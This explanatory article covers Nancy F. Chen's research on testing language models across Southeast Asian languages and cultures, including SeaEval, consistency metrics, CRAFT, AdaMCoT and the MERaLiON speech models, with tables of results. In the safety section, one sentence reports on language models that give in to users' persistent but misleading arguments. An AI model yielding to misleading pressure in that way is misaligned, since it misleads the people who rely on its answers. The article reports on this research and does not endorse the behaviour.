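# Nancy F. Chen on testing AI beyond English in Southeast Asia

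## Who is Nancy F. Chen, and what has she argued in public?

Nancy F. Chen is a speech and language researcher at A\*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, where she leads a group working on ethical and trustworthy AI. She argues that AI systems should be tested in the languages people use them in, and on the local knowledge that goes with those languages, because a good score on a standard test can hide wrong or contradictory answers. In her keynote *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models*, given at a Taiwanese conference, Chen (2023) headed one slide "Existing Metrics Overlook Variations in Semantics & Multilinguality", meaning that the usual scores don't measure what happens when a user rewords a question or asks it in another language.

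### The basic terms and the languages of the region

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chen explained it to the Taiwanese audience as a game in which the player guesses whether "you", "me" or "god" comes after "Thank". Most English speakers would pick "you". A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds a whole answer by guessing one word after another. How well it guesses depends on the text it learned from, so a model that has seen a great deal of English and little Malay has less to base its guesses on when a user writes in Malay.

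A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. A model's score on an English benchmark gives little evidence of how well it handles Tamil.

A low-resource language is one with little text or speech data for training and testing AI. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource. A phone may, for example, take dictation in English but have no setting for the language its owner's grandparents speak. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says a lack of money, infrastructure or linguistic expertise may also hold such languages back.

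Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. Chen gave an example, without using the term, in A\*STAR Research's *Talking points* (2023), a feature in the agency's own magazine. She said her son calls himself "didi", Mandarin for "younger brother", and might be confused to hear that his mother has a didi who is someone else. Her point was that a computer, like a small child, can lose track of whom a word refers to when the speaker changes. But using "didi" in an English sentence is also code-switching, of a kind common in bilingual families.

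Singlish is colloquial Singapore English, which draws words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. In a Singapore coffee shop, "teh O" means black tea without milk. Chen used the term as an example in her keynote and traced the "O" to Hokkien, a Chinese language, where it means black. Someone who knew only standard English would probably read it as a letter or a zero.

Singapore has four commonly used languages: English, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Tamil. Across Southeast Asia, people speak over 1,200, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025). More than 700 of these are spoken in Indonesia, and even Cambodia, with 17 million inhabitants, has an estimated 27. Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, also cited more than 1,200 "languages and dialects" when she explained why Singapore had built SEA-LION, a language model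 for the region. The total depends on where one draws the line between a language and a dialect, but Chen's argument would hold even if the total were half as large.

The models mostly come from elsewhere. US-based companies produce 40 per cent of large language models, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, and many of these were trained mainly on English. In *Redefining AI Safety* (2026), Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), criticises existing safety frameworks for relying on English benchmarks and Western-centric data.

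### From speech search to language models

Chen worked on speech before she turned to language models. She received her doctorate from MIT and Harvard in 2011, after researching multilingual speech processing at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. Her work in those years also covered variation within a single language. In October 2008, she gave a seminar on how a computer could characterise English dialects by their sound rules.

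She then led a team spread across continents in the Open Keyword Search evaluations, which the US standards agency NIST ran from 2013 to 2016. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the team's work through its Babel programme. A keyword search system has to find a given word or phrase in a large body of recorded speech. The low-resource version is harder because developers have little transcribed audio to build the system with. Chen describes her team as one of the top performers. In January 2014 she gave a seminar in Taiwan on strategies for keyword search in Vietnamese, which her benchmark also included nine years later.

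This background is relevant to her later argument because a team that builds speech tools for one unfamiliar language after another quickly learns how much of its English experience carries over. The NIST evaluations also let rival teams compare results on the same tests, so Chen's work had been tested on benchmarks for years before she helped to make one.

Chen's work in education includes a speech evaluation system for pupils studying Malay and Tamil at home. A\*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research and a spin-off company, CommonTown, put it into the Ministry of Education's online learning platform in 2021. The system scored a child's reading aloud on pronunciation, fluency and intonation, and gave feedback so that the child could correct mistakes without a teacher present. Chen told A\*STAR Research that her team wanted Singapore's children to be able to keep learning "minority languages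 like Malay and Tamil". Her team later won a grant to build virtual tutors that talk with six- and seven-year-olds about pictures, in Malay, Tamil and Mandarin. If a tool that scores reading performs poorly in one language, children who read that language correctly may be marked wrong.

Chen was a programme chair of ICLR in 2023 and of NeurIPS in 2025, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, where programme chairs oversee the review and selection of papers. These posts are a sign of her peers' confidence, but they don't directly support any particular claim about benchmarks. At A\*STAR, she formerly led the Multimodal Generative AI group and the AI for Education programme. According to A\*STAR Research's profile, *Nancy F. Chen*, she has also led research for MERaLiON, the agency's family of speech and text models for Singapore and Southeast Asia. A\*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at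 EMNLP 2026* (2026) gives her title as Group Lead for Ethical and Trustworthy AI at the agency's Centre for Frontier AI Research.

### The talks and interviews

SeaEval, a benchmark from Chen's group, tests multilingual models on language tasks, reasoning, cultural knowledge and consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) posted the first version of the paper, *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models*, on 9 September 2023, with Chen as the last of seven authors. She presented SeaEval in Prague three days later, and it remained the subject of her best-documented talks into the following spring.

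| Date | Occasion | Title or subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2023 | SLaTE, a workshop on speech technology in education, Dublin | Inclusive AI for language learning | Title |
| 12 September 2023 | "Taming LLM" workshop at SIGDIAL and INLG, Prague | SeaEval | Title, and the paper of the same name |
| 29 September 2023 | IMDA technical sharing session, Singapore | Large language models | Video |
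| 20 October 2023 | ROCLING, Taiwan's computational linguistics conference | SeaEval | Slides |
| 14 April 2024 | Workshop on self-supervision in audio and speech at ICASSP, Seoul | SeaEval, now for "Multilingual and Multicultural" models | Title |
| 15 April 2024 | Workshop on hands-free speech communication at ICASSP, Seoul | Conversational AI for inclusivity in education | Title |
| 2025 | MMM, ACPA, O-COCOSDA, and the CODI-CRAC workshop at EMNLP | Not listed | Venues, with a news item for ACPA |
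| May 2026 | LREC, Palma de Mallorca | Language resources as the backbone of AI | One-line description by the programme chairs |
| 2026 | CCL, China's national computational linguistics conference | Not listed | Venue |

The ROCLING slides give the fullest account of her reasoning in her own words. She began with accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and drew it as a line from poorer to better performance. She then added a second dimension for rewording and a third for language. For both, she compared the expected behaviour, a steady score, with what her group had observed. She wrote that for factual or scientific questions "one would anticipate consistent answers across languages", but many models did not give them. The version of SeaEval she presented covered English, Chinese, Malay, Indonesian and Vietnamese, but not Tamil, which is one of Singapore's four common languages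 and one that her own teaching tools supported.

She concluded in the slides that SeaEval "can serve as a launchpad" for closer study of how models perform across languages and cultures. She was arguing for more testing and did not present her own test as sufficient. She also called for models with better "multilingual contextualization", which is a task for developers.

There is less evidence of what Chen has argued outside the SeaEval talks. She lists her 2025 keynotes by venue, without titles, so the list shows the range of her audiences, from multimedia researchers at MMM to specialists in Asian speech data at O-COCOSDA, but not what she told them. For LREC, a conference devoted to language data and evaluation, the programme chairs wrote in Piperidis, Bel and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Language Resources and Evaluation Conference*, that she "discusses language resources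 as the backbone of AI", which is their wording rather than hers. Language resources are the collections of text, recordings and annotations that researchers use to build and test systems.

Press coverage of Chen tends to focus on education and her career. *Tamil Murasu*, Singapore's Tamil daily, interviewed her in September 2020, and the Chinese-language *Lianhe Zaobao* covered her team's work on personalised language models for teaching on 25 December 2023. Both articles have English translations. The magazine *Asian Scientist* quoted her in "Language Models Running Wild" in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and *ELLE* ran a feature on her in March 2025. Her most accessible remarks on language, including the story about her son, are in the "Talking points" feature. Chen calls it the July 2023 cover story, but the online version is dated 13 September.

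### The turn to safety and governance

Chen now describes her research as grounded in speech, multilingual and multicultural modelling, with a current focus on AI safety, AI governance and how AI is changing work and learning. In an earlier biography, from her time at the Institute for Infocomm Research, she listed generative AI, conversational AI and language generation, with uses in education, healthcare, journalism and defence. Safety and governance appear in neither that biography nor the ROCLING slides. In the slides, "bias" refers to a model's tendency to favour, for example, an answer in a certain position on the list.

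Several A\*STAR scientists spoke in the "Talking points" feature. Chen talked about reference, teaching and the spread of generative methods, while her colleague Joey Tianyi Zhou, of the Centre for Frontier AI Research, raised the harm that biased training data can do and described work on protecting models against inputs designed to deceive them. Three years later, Chen leads the Ethical and Trustworthy AI group at that centre. The group is one of the centre's four research pillars, and A\*STAR defines its purpose as advancing "safe, transparent AI that reasons in context" and acts responsibly. A\*STAR's reason, given in *Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, is that modern AI systems are probabilistic, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and check than that of ordinary software.

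Her subject has changed only in part. Among the articles that A\*STAR Research lists on her work, one from August 2026 is about language models that give in to a user's persistent but misleading arguments, a weakness relevant to safety research. The next, from October 2026, is again about multilingual work, specifically models that reason and look up knowledge in an alternative language. Her older and newer work are naturally connected. If a model gives a sound answer in English and a false one in Malay, a linguist would see a translation problem and a regulator a reliability problem, but both could find it with the same test. Chen may well have made that connection in her recent talks. In the 2023 slides, and in the titles of her 2024 keynotes, she makes the case on grounds of language, culture and education.

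## What do accuracy scores miss when a question is reworded or translated?

In her ROCLING keynote, Chen criticized accuracy scores by raising four questions: whether a model's answers stay the same when the instruction is reworded, whether it states the same facts in different languages, whether the order of the answer options matters, and whether multilingual models are equally good in every language. She answered them with results from SeaEval, and most of the models did badly on all four.

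### Rewording the instruction

In her first example, LLaMA-2-70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, had to say how many whole numbers are factors of both 120 and 40. The options were 1, 3, 4 and 8. When the instruction began "Please choose the correct answer from the options provided", the model correctly picked 8 (the shared factors are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40). When the instruction read "Please select the correct answer for the multi-choice question", it picked 4, although the question and options were the same. On another slide, the same model correctly named the coast redwood as the tallest tree on Earth under one instruction but named the giant sequoia under another.

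To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had language-processing experts write five versions of the instruction for each dataset and ran the models on all five. ChatGPT's scores varied less across the five versions than the LLaMA-2 models' scores did. Some wordings suit one model better than another, so a test with a single wording may rank the weaker model higher.

SeaEval therefore uses the median of the five scores as a model's result. This makes the ranking fairer, but the median doesn't show how low the worst score is. If a model scored 70, 69, 68, 50 and 45 (invented figures), its median would be 68, but a user who phrased a request the fifth way would get much worse results. The paper's charts also show the range, which is more useful to that user.

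### How SeaEval works

The benchmark has four types of task. In the first version of the paper, they broke down as follows.

| Task type | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classic language tasks | 18 | Translate into English from Malay, Indonesian, Vietnamese or Chinese, judge sentiment, summarise a dialogue |
| Complex reasoning | 4 | Answer exam questions in English or Chinese |
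| Cultural understanding | 4, all new | Answer questions about Singapore, China and the United States, translate Singlish |
| Cross-lingual consistency | 2, both new | Answer the same questions in English, Chinese and Indonesian |

Running large models is expensive, so the researchers took a random sample from each existing dataset, often 300 items. They turned most tasks into multiple-choice questions because a program can't easily mark free-form answers. For translation and summaries, they kept the usual scores, which count the words or phrases the output shares with a human-written version. The main comparison covered seven models: four from Meta's LLaMA family, the Chinese-English model Baichuan-13B-Chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

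Accounts of the benchmark's size differ, and the one to use is the list in the version of the paper published at the NAACL conference in 2024. It has 29 datasets, 7 of them new, in 7 languages plus Singlish. Chen's slides and the first version of the paper give 28 datasets, 6 of them new, in 5 languages. The published paper's introduction still has the old counts of 28 and 6, which may explain why A\*STAR's magazine article *Dissolving cross-cultural boundaries* (2025) gives a mixture of 28 datasets, 7 of them new, in 7 languages.

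### The same fact in several languages

The two consistency datasets are Cross-MMLU and Cross-LogiQA. The questions in Cross-MMLU come from MMLU, a large set of English exam questions on many subjects, and those in Cross-LogiQA come from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic puzzles. The researchers chose questions that rely on common knowledge and left out those whose answers might vary from place to place. Where no version existed in the target language, they translated the question with Google's translation service and had native speakers check the result.

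One question asks which colour of light bends more than green when white light passes through a prism. ChatGPT correctly chose blue in English, but chose red in Chinese and "none of these" in Indonesian. The paper prints the question in fifteen languages, and ChatGPT got it right in eight. It failed in Malay, Tamil, Thai and Filipino, which fits the idea that it does worse in languages where it has less text to learn from, but it also failed in German and succeeded in Vietnamese. One question is enough to show that a model can give contradictory answers in different languages, but not to rank the languages.

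Wang and colleagues measured the problem with a consistency score:

Consistency = questions with the same answer in every language ÷ all questions

In the first version, a question counted only if the model chose the same option in English, Chinese and Indonesian. Whether the option was correct made no difference. The researchers then combined this score with accuracy in a single figure, AC3, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

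AC3 = 2 × accuracy × consistency ÷ (accuracy + consistency)

A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 0.60 and a consistency of 0.40 would have an AC3 of 2 × 0.24 ÷ 1.00, or 0.48, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.50. If its accuracy were 0.90 and its consistency 0.10, the average would still be 0.50, but AC3 would fall to 0.18. AC3 is a harmonic mean, so it drops further below the average as the two scores move apart, and a high score on either measure can't make up for a low score on the other.

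On Cross-MMLU, the first version of the paper reports a consistency of 39 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, 52 per cent for ChatGPT and 80 per cent for GPT-4. ChatGPT therefore gave conflicting answers to almost half the questions. The published version reports 47 per cent for ChatGPT, 54 per cent for BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, and 75 per cent for GPT-4. It covers more languages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4 is far ahead in both versions, but still some way from the consistent answers that Chen said one would expect.

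### Answer order and the lead of English

Chen's third question was about exposure bias, which includes the tendency to favour an option because of its position in a list. If a model tends to pick the first option and the correct answer is often first in the test, its score will overstate its ability. Wang and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options for LLaMA-2 and for Alpaca, a model derived from the original LLaMA, on a sentiment task and on the Singapore questions, and some scores fell. SeaEval now shuffles the options wherever it can, leaving only choices such as "all of the above" in place. The problem is easy to correct in a test, but a user who lists three options in a prompt may still encounter it.

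Chen's last question was whether models are equally good in different languages. On the consistency datasets, all the models except Baichuan did better in English than in Chinese or Indonesian. Baichuan did better in Chinese, and it beat ChatGPT on the Chinese-language tests although it has only 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that training on local text helps. It also suggests that models do better in English because of the choices developers make about data.

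GPT-4's performance dropped by "over 10 percent" when it switched from English to languages such as Vietnamese, according to A\*STAR. The article doesn't specify the task or whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the drop's size.

Developers can also make the imbalance worse during instruction tuning, a stage that usually follows a model's main training, in which it learns from examples of requests and good answers. One of Chen's slides is headed "Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Models after English Instruction Tuning". Catastrophic forgetting means that a model loses earlier skills while it learns new ones. Here, a model with some command of several languages lost part of it because all the new examples were in English. The size of the loss isn't given in the heading. A developer who tunes a multilingual model in English should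 therefore test the other languages again afterwards.

### Two weaknesses in the measure

A model can score well on consistency by repeating the same mistake. Suppose a model picks option A whatever the question, from four options that appear in the same order in every language. It would be right about a quarter of the time and perfectly consistent, which gives it an AC3 of 0.40. The invented model above, which was right on 60 per cent of questions, scored only 0.48. Consistency is therefore useful for finding faults, but if developers use it as a target, it needs to be reported alongside accuracy in each language.

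The second weakness is translation. If a translated question is unclear, a model may change its answer for good reason, and the score will count that as inconsistency. For example, the Vietnamese version of the prism question uses "xanh" for green, but "xanh" can also mean blue, and the correct option is a more specific phrase for sky blue. ChatGPT coped with this, but another model could reasonably have answered differently. Checks by native speakers reduce such problems but don't eliminate them.

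Even a good translation is a question written for a different public. In *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu and Zhang (2025) built two tests from local material, one of them based on everyday conversations in Southeast Asia. They found that these tests differentiated models better than translated benchmarks did. Their result is a good reason to write new questions for the region, but such questions can't replace Cross-MMLU, because checking whether a model contradicts itself across languages requires translating the same question into each one.

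### Letting a model think in another language

The models in Chen's keynote date from 2023. *AdaMCoT* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, reports newer results on the same two datasets. It is probably the study behind "Polyglot AI", the October 2026 article from A\*STAR Research. Zheng, Huang and colleagues started from the observation that a model may hold a fact in one language and fail to use it in another. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to choose a language to reason in before answering.

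To train the small model, the researchers take a question in Malay, such as one about China's most representative animal, and also put it to the model in English, Chinese and Indonesian. GPT-4o, a stronger model, turns each foreign-language answer into a Malay one and scores all the candidates from 0 to 10 on factual accuracy, invented content, repetition and how well they follow the instruction. The small model then learns from the best answer and the reasoning that led to it, provided the answer scored at least 9. After enough of these examples, the model chooses without being told whether to reason in another language or answer directly.

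In one case, the untrained Llama model named the wrong road when asked in Indonesian for Singapore's longest expressway. The trained model reasoned in English and named the right one. Reasoning in English wasn't always best, however. On a set of open-ended requests in Indonesian, the untrained model averaged 7.51 out of 10, a version that always reasoned in English got 7.86, and the version that chose its language got 8.13. GPT-4o both graded these answers and picked the training examples, so it may have favoured answers like those it had selected, a problem the multiple-choice results don't have.

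| Test and model | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-MMLU, Llama before | 82.0 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Cross-MMLU, Llama after | 84.0 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| Cross-MMLU, Qwen before | 84.0 | 80.7 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Cross-MMLU, Qwen after | 84.7 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 91.3 |
| Cross-LogiQA, Llama before | 61.4 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 51.1 |
| Cross-LogiQA, Llama after | 64.2 | 59.7 | 49.4 | 71.0 |
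| Cross-LogiQA, Qwen before | 69.3 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| Cross-LogiQA, Qwen after | 75.0 | 73.9 | 62.5 | 85.8 |

*Per cent. The language columns give accuracy.*

Consistency rose by 16 to 27 points. Accuracy rose much less, and in one case it fell. Llama's gap in Indonesian stayed at about 15 points on both tests after the training, while Qwen's narrowed by about 2 points.

Some of the new consistency comes from the model repeating the same wrong answer across languages. On Cross-LogiQA, the trained Qwen model gave the same answer in all three languages to 85.8 per cent of the questions, but it was right in Indonesian on only 62.5 per cent. So it gave the same wrong answer in all three languages on at least 23 per cent of the questions. Before training, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 4 per cent. AC3 rose from about 63 to 77 with training, while average accuracy rose only from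 66 to 70, so a developer who looked at AC3 alone would greatly overestimate how much the model had improved.

Zheng and colleagues also used a translated version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test for common misconceptions. The translated version covers more of the region's languages.

| Accuracy, per cent | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
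| English | 57.2 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Indonesian | 46.9 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 52.4 |
| Vietnamese | 52.5 | 61.5 | 54.9 | 47.5 |
| Tamil | 49.4 | 45.6 | 23.0 | 31.2 |

The trained Llama model improved in every one of the 32 languages except Tamil, where it corrected 106 answers but made 134 correct ones wrong. Qwen improved in 26 languages and got worse in six, including Indonesian and Vietnamese. The study supports the claim that reasoning in another language can improve answers, but for Southeast Asia the benefit depends on the model and the language. An average over all 32 languages would have hidden the losses, which is a fairly good argument for Chen's kind of testing, although the paper is about something else.

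### How far has the gap closed?

Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B had a consistency of 67 per cent on Cross-MMLU and Qwen2.5 7B had 73 per cent. Both models came out in 2024. A year earlier, ChatGPT had scored 52 per cent and GPT-4 had scored 80 per cent, but the set of questions changed in between, so the comparison is loose. Small models that anyone can download now seem to contradict themselves less than the most popular chatbot did in 2023. The largest models of 2026 are much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but these figures don't measure their consistency.

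SEA-HELM, from the national programme AI Singapore, is the main current scoreboard for the region's languages. Ngui (2025), in *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*, described it as covering Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino and Tamil. Its tasks include translation, reasoning, grammar, following instructions and conversation over several turns. It puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them first by skill, then by language, so that each language counts equally. A model therefore can't get a high overall score by doing well in Indonesian, for which there is far more text, while doing poorly in Tamil.

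SEA-HELM addresses a different question from Chen's. It ranks models on Southeast Asian languages but doesn't score English, so the total doesn't show how much worse a model does in those languages than in English. The average of its task scores also doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in Thai and Vietnamese. The test ran each model at the setting that makes its output most predictable, which isn't how people normally use it. To capture how much answers vary between runs, Ngui planned for the next version to run models several times at their usual settings and report the margin of error.

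Researchers outside Chen's group still report a gap. In *Toward Robust Multilingual Adaptation of LLMs for Low-Resource Languages* (2025, revised January 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote that models "continue to struggle" with low-resource languages. They blamed scarce training data, translation errors and unstable links between the same meaning in different languages. In *CCL-XCoT* (2025), which Chen did not co-write, her A\*STAR colleagues Zheng, Lee and others similarly described multilingual models as prone to inventing facts, especially in low-resource languages. A researcher in *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models*, an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, was a little more hopeful about remedies, saying that extra training in one language can improve similar ones.

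There is least evidence for the languages where it is probably needed most. In 2025, AI Singapore was still preparing to add Malay and Burmese to SEA-HELM and was looking for people to contribute material in Khmer and Lao.

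## Why do local culture and mixed-language speech need their own tests?

SeaEval's consistency tests leave out questions whose answers vary from place to place. Chen illustrated the kind of knowledge this excludes with a drink order in a Singapore coffee shop. "Kopi" means coffee with condensed milk, and customers add a word or two to change the milk or the sugar. "Kopi C" comes with evaporated milk and sugar, and "siew dai" means less sweet, so a "kopi C siew dai" is a less sweet coffee with evaporated milk.

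### One order, several languages

In that drink order, "kopi" is Malay and "siew dai" is Cantonese, according to Wang and colleagues, who also trace "teh", the word for tea, to Hokkien. On her slide, Chen traced coffee further back, to the Arabic "qahwah". The two accounts are compatible, since a word can pass through several languages. The origin of the "C" is less certain. Chen derived it from a Mandarin word for thin or diluted, but Singaporeans also explain it as Hainanese for "fresh" or as short for Carnation, a brand of evaporated milk. For a test, the meaning matters more than the origin, and the drink is the same under all three explanations.

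One SeaEval question asks which of four drinks has the most calories: teh O, teh siew dai, kopi or kopi C. The model has to work out what the names mean, recall what goes into each drink and know that condensed milk already contains sugar, whereas plain tea and coffee have almost no calories. The official answer is kopi. But whether kopi has more calories than kopi C depends on how much condensed milk goes into one and how much sugar into the other, so a model could know both recipes and still choose the "wrong" drink.

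Translating an English test can't produce a question like this, because translation keeps the original subject. Someone who knows the drinks has to write the question about kopi. Putting that question into standard English would also spoil it, because replacing "kopi C" with "coffee with evaporated milk" explains the term the question is meant to test.

### How SeaEval tests local knowledge

Wang and colleagues hired linguists to write the cultural questions. They wanted knowledge that came from the region and reflected its norms, and they preferred to keep expressions in the original language where translation would lose something. The linguists drew on suggestions from residents, government websites, history textbooks and exams, heritage materials and earlier research. For China and the United States, they also picked questions from existing exam collections. The published benchmark has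 102 questions on Singapore, 102 on the United States, 105 on China and 100 on the Philippines. A separate set has 546 Singlish sentences for the model to translate into standard English.

The Singapore questions are in English, so a low score suggests missing local knowledge rather than weak Malay or Tamil. The drawback is that the test uses English even for practices that Singaporeans discuss mainly in Malay or Tamil.

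GPT-4 led on most of SeaEval's datasets, but the Chinese-English model Baichuan-2 beat it on the questions about China. *CRAFT* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Chen co-wrote, gives exact scores for four other models on three of the datasets.

| Accuracy, per cent | Singapore | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 58.4 | 74.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 62.1 | 54.6 | 69.8 |
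| Mistral-7B | 62.1 | 48.6 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39.8 | 35.4 | 50.1 |

All four models did worst on the Philippines, and all but Mistral did best on the United States. Models that learned mostly from American and other Western text would be expected to score this way, but the linguists wrote different questions for each country, and the Philippine ones may be harder. Each set also has only about 100 questions, so a score has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, if the questions are treated as a random sample of those the linguists could have asked. That is precise enough to separate LLaMA-2 from ChatGPT, but not to rank ChatGPT, LLaMA-3 and Mistral on Singapore.

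### Teaching a model local knowledge

CRAFT is a method for improving such scores without paying people to write training examples. It won the best paper award at C3NLP, a workshop at the ACL conference in Bangkok in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The researchers listed at least 150 keywords for each region, such as "Merlion" and "National Day Parade" for Singapore. They cut English web documents into short passages and kept those that contained at least two of the keywords. This gave them 35,000 passages each for Singapore and the United States, and 25,000 for the Philippines.
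2. A small language model, Zephyr-7B, wrote a question about the local content of each passage.
3. Zephyr answered the question with the passage in front of it. For comparison, ChatGPT-3.5 answered it without the passage.
4. The researchers mixed 20,000 of these questions and answers with 50,000 general ones and trained Mistral-7B on the mixture.

A\*STAR's *Advancing Southeast Asian Natural Language Processing with Culturally Aware Models* (2024) gives the size of the text collection as "up to a trillion tokens" (words or parts of words). The paper's figure is over 600 billion, and the passages came from a subset of just over 200 billion.

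The table shows the results with Zephyr's answers. The top row is the same model after training on the general examples alone.

| Local material added | Singapore test | Philippines test | United States test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| Singapore | 68.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| Philippines | 64.3 | 49.2 | 65.4 |
| United States | 65.3 | 48.4 | 67.1 |

*Accuracy, per cent.*

Each region's material worked best on that region's own test, which is good evidence that the method teaches some local knowledge. But the gains are small. The 5.7-point gain for Singapore is about six more correct answers on a test of 102 questions. American material also raised the Singapore score by 2.7 points, nearly half as much as Singaporean material did, and it produced most of the gain on the Philippine test, so part of the improvement probably comes from having more training examples of any kind.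 The score on a sample of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, from 58.5 to 59.8.

Answers written without the passage helped much less, raising the Singapore score only to 64.2, although ChatGPT-3.5 was generally the stronger of the two models that wrote answers. A model that lacks local knowledge can't easily provide it to another model.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Singapore gained most because English sources document it well, even though it makes up a small part of the collection. Material on the Philippines was more scattered and harder to find. The researchers also acknowledge that English text misses concepts found in other languages, including mainly spoken ones. The sample questions have a further weakness. One labelled as Singaporean is about what Kuala Lumpur, the capital of Malaysia, offers event planners, and another is about the refurbishment of a hotel on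 Orchard Road. Keyword searches of the English web will find a lot of text written for visitors.

### Culture or trivia?

Critics of cultural benchmarks say the questions reduce a culture to national trivia. A visitor can memorise the names of festivals and still not know when it is rude to refuse food, or whether a remark is a joke. Anthropologists use "thick description" to mean an account that includes the background needed to understand an action's meaning. A multiple-choice question has little room for that background. It also needs one correct answer, although Singaporeans of different ages, religions and languages may give different ones.

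The objection applies to some of this material more than to the rest. The calorie question requires several steps of reasoning about an everyday habit, but one of CRAFT's answers gives the years a hotel's two towers were built, which is trivia.

Chen's papers partly answer this. In the SeaEval paper, she and her co-authors call for more languages and cultural datasets, and acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover subjective questions or conversations. A\*STAR says the CRAFT team plans to extend the method to multi-turn dialogues. This would widen the coverage, but neither paper addresses whether a country is the right unit or whether a question about culture can have a single right answer. A high score isn't the same as cultural understanding, but a low one is still useful, because a model that can't tell kopi from kopi C is unlikely to grasp anything subtler.

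### What speech adds to text

At a workshop on generative models at ICLR 2025, Chen argued that speech and audio reveal "spatial, temporal, and social dynamics that remain invisible to text-based models". The Singlish reply "can", for instance, may be a promise or a doubtful question depending on the speaker's tone, and a bare transcript doesn't show which. She added that a mix of cultures and languages makes people's intentions even harder to interpret. Her examples of where this matters included healthcare, robotics and SingaKids, an AI tutor for young children.

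The talk was about MERaLiON (Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network). *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Chen co-wrote, describes the first version, which has three parts. An audio encoder, adapted from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns sound into lists of numbers. An adapter condenses these into 100 units that a language model can process, and SEA-LION, the regional language model, generates the reply. The team trained the system on 260,000 hours of audio, much of it from IMDA's National Speech Corpus, after removing recordings with wrong labels.

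The main competing system was a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model processes the transcript. Because the language model receives no audio, the comparison is a fair test of Chen's argument.

| System | Word errors, single sentences | Word errors, dialogue | Spoken questions | Dialogue summaries | Accent | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON | 4.5 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 80.0 |
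| Cascade | 20.0 | 29.7 | 66.9 | 53.2 | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.2 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 65.0 |
| WavLLM | 18.2 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 39.5 | 1.5 | 47.9 |

*Results on Singlish recordings. Lower is better for word errors, higher for everything else.*

The word error rate is the usual measure of speech recognition:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

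MERaLiON made the fewest errors, but in dialogue it still made about one for every five words. It was far better at identifying accent and gender, which are hard to infer from a transcript. The cascade did better on questions about what the speakers said.

These recordings come from the same corpus as much of MERaLiON's training data, which gives the model an advantage on them. On a separate set of questions about public speeches in Singapore, MERaLiON scored 60.3 and the cascade scored 73.1. *Advancing Singlish Understanding* (2025) reports a similar result for SingAudioLLM, a model trained on the cleaned corpus, which scored 56.3 on those questions, the lowest of six systems. Training on Singlish clearly helps with transcription, but there is less evidence that it helps a model understand kinds of local speech it wasn't trained on.

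For more general tests, He and colleagues used *AudioBench* (2024), a framework for comparing models that take audio as input. They report results on 19 datasets in five areas: transcription, translation, spoken questions, spoken instructions and what a voice reveals about the speaker. The cascade was ahead on 12 datasets, MERaLiON on five, and they tied on two. MERaLiON again did better on accent and gender, but on emotion it scored 30.2 against 47.4 for the cascade, which had only the words to go on. He and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of good data and the limits of the audio encoder. Chen is surely right that a voice carries social information, but this model could use only some of it, and its weakness on emotion matters a great deal because its name describes it as "empathetic".

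### Mixed languages and the wider region

The Singlish averages don't show how well MERaLiON handles sentences that switch language, because they don't separate such sentences from the rest. Research on code-switching also concentrates on English mixed with Mandarin, so *Can we train ASR systems on Code-switch without real code-switch data?* (2025) covers Malay with English, Mandarin with Malay, and Tamil with English instead. Recordings of these mixtures are scarce, so the researchers made artificial ones by splicing together speech in single languages. They swapped whole phrases rather than single words, since Singaporeans mostly switch that way.

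Researchers are still working on speech that mixes English and Mandarin. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes further training of three models, including a small version of MERaLiON-2, the second MERaLiON release. The small MERaLiON-2 model had already been trained on a large amount of code-switched speech.

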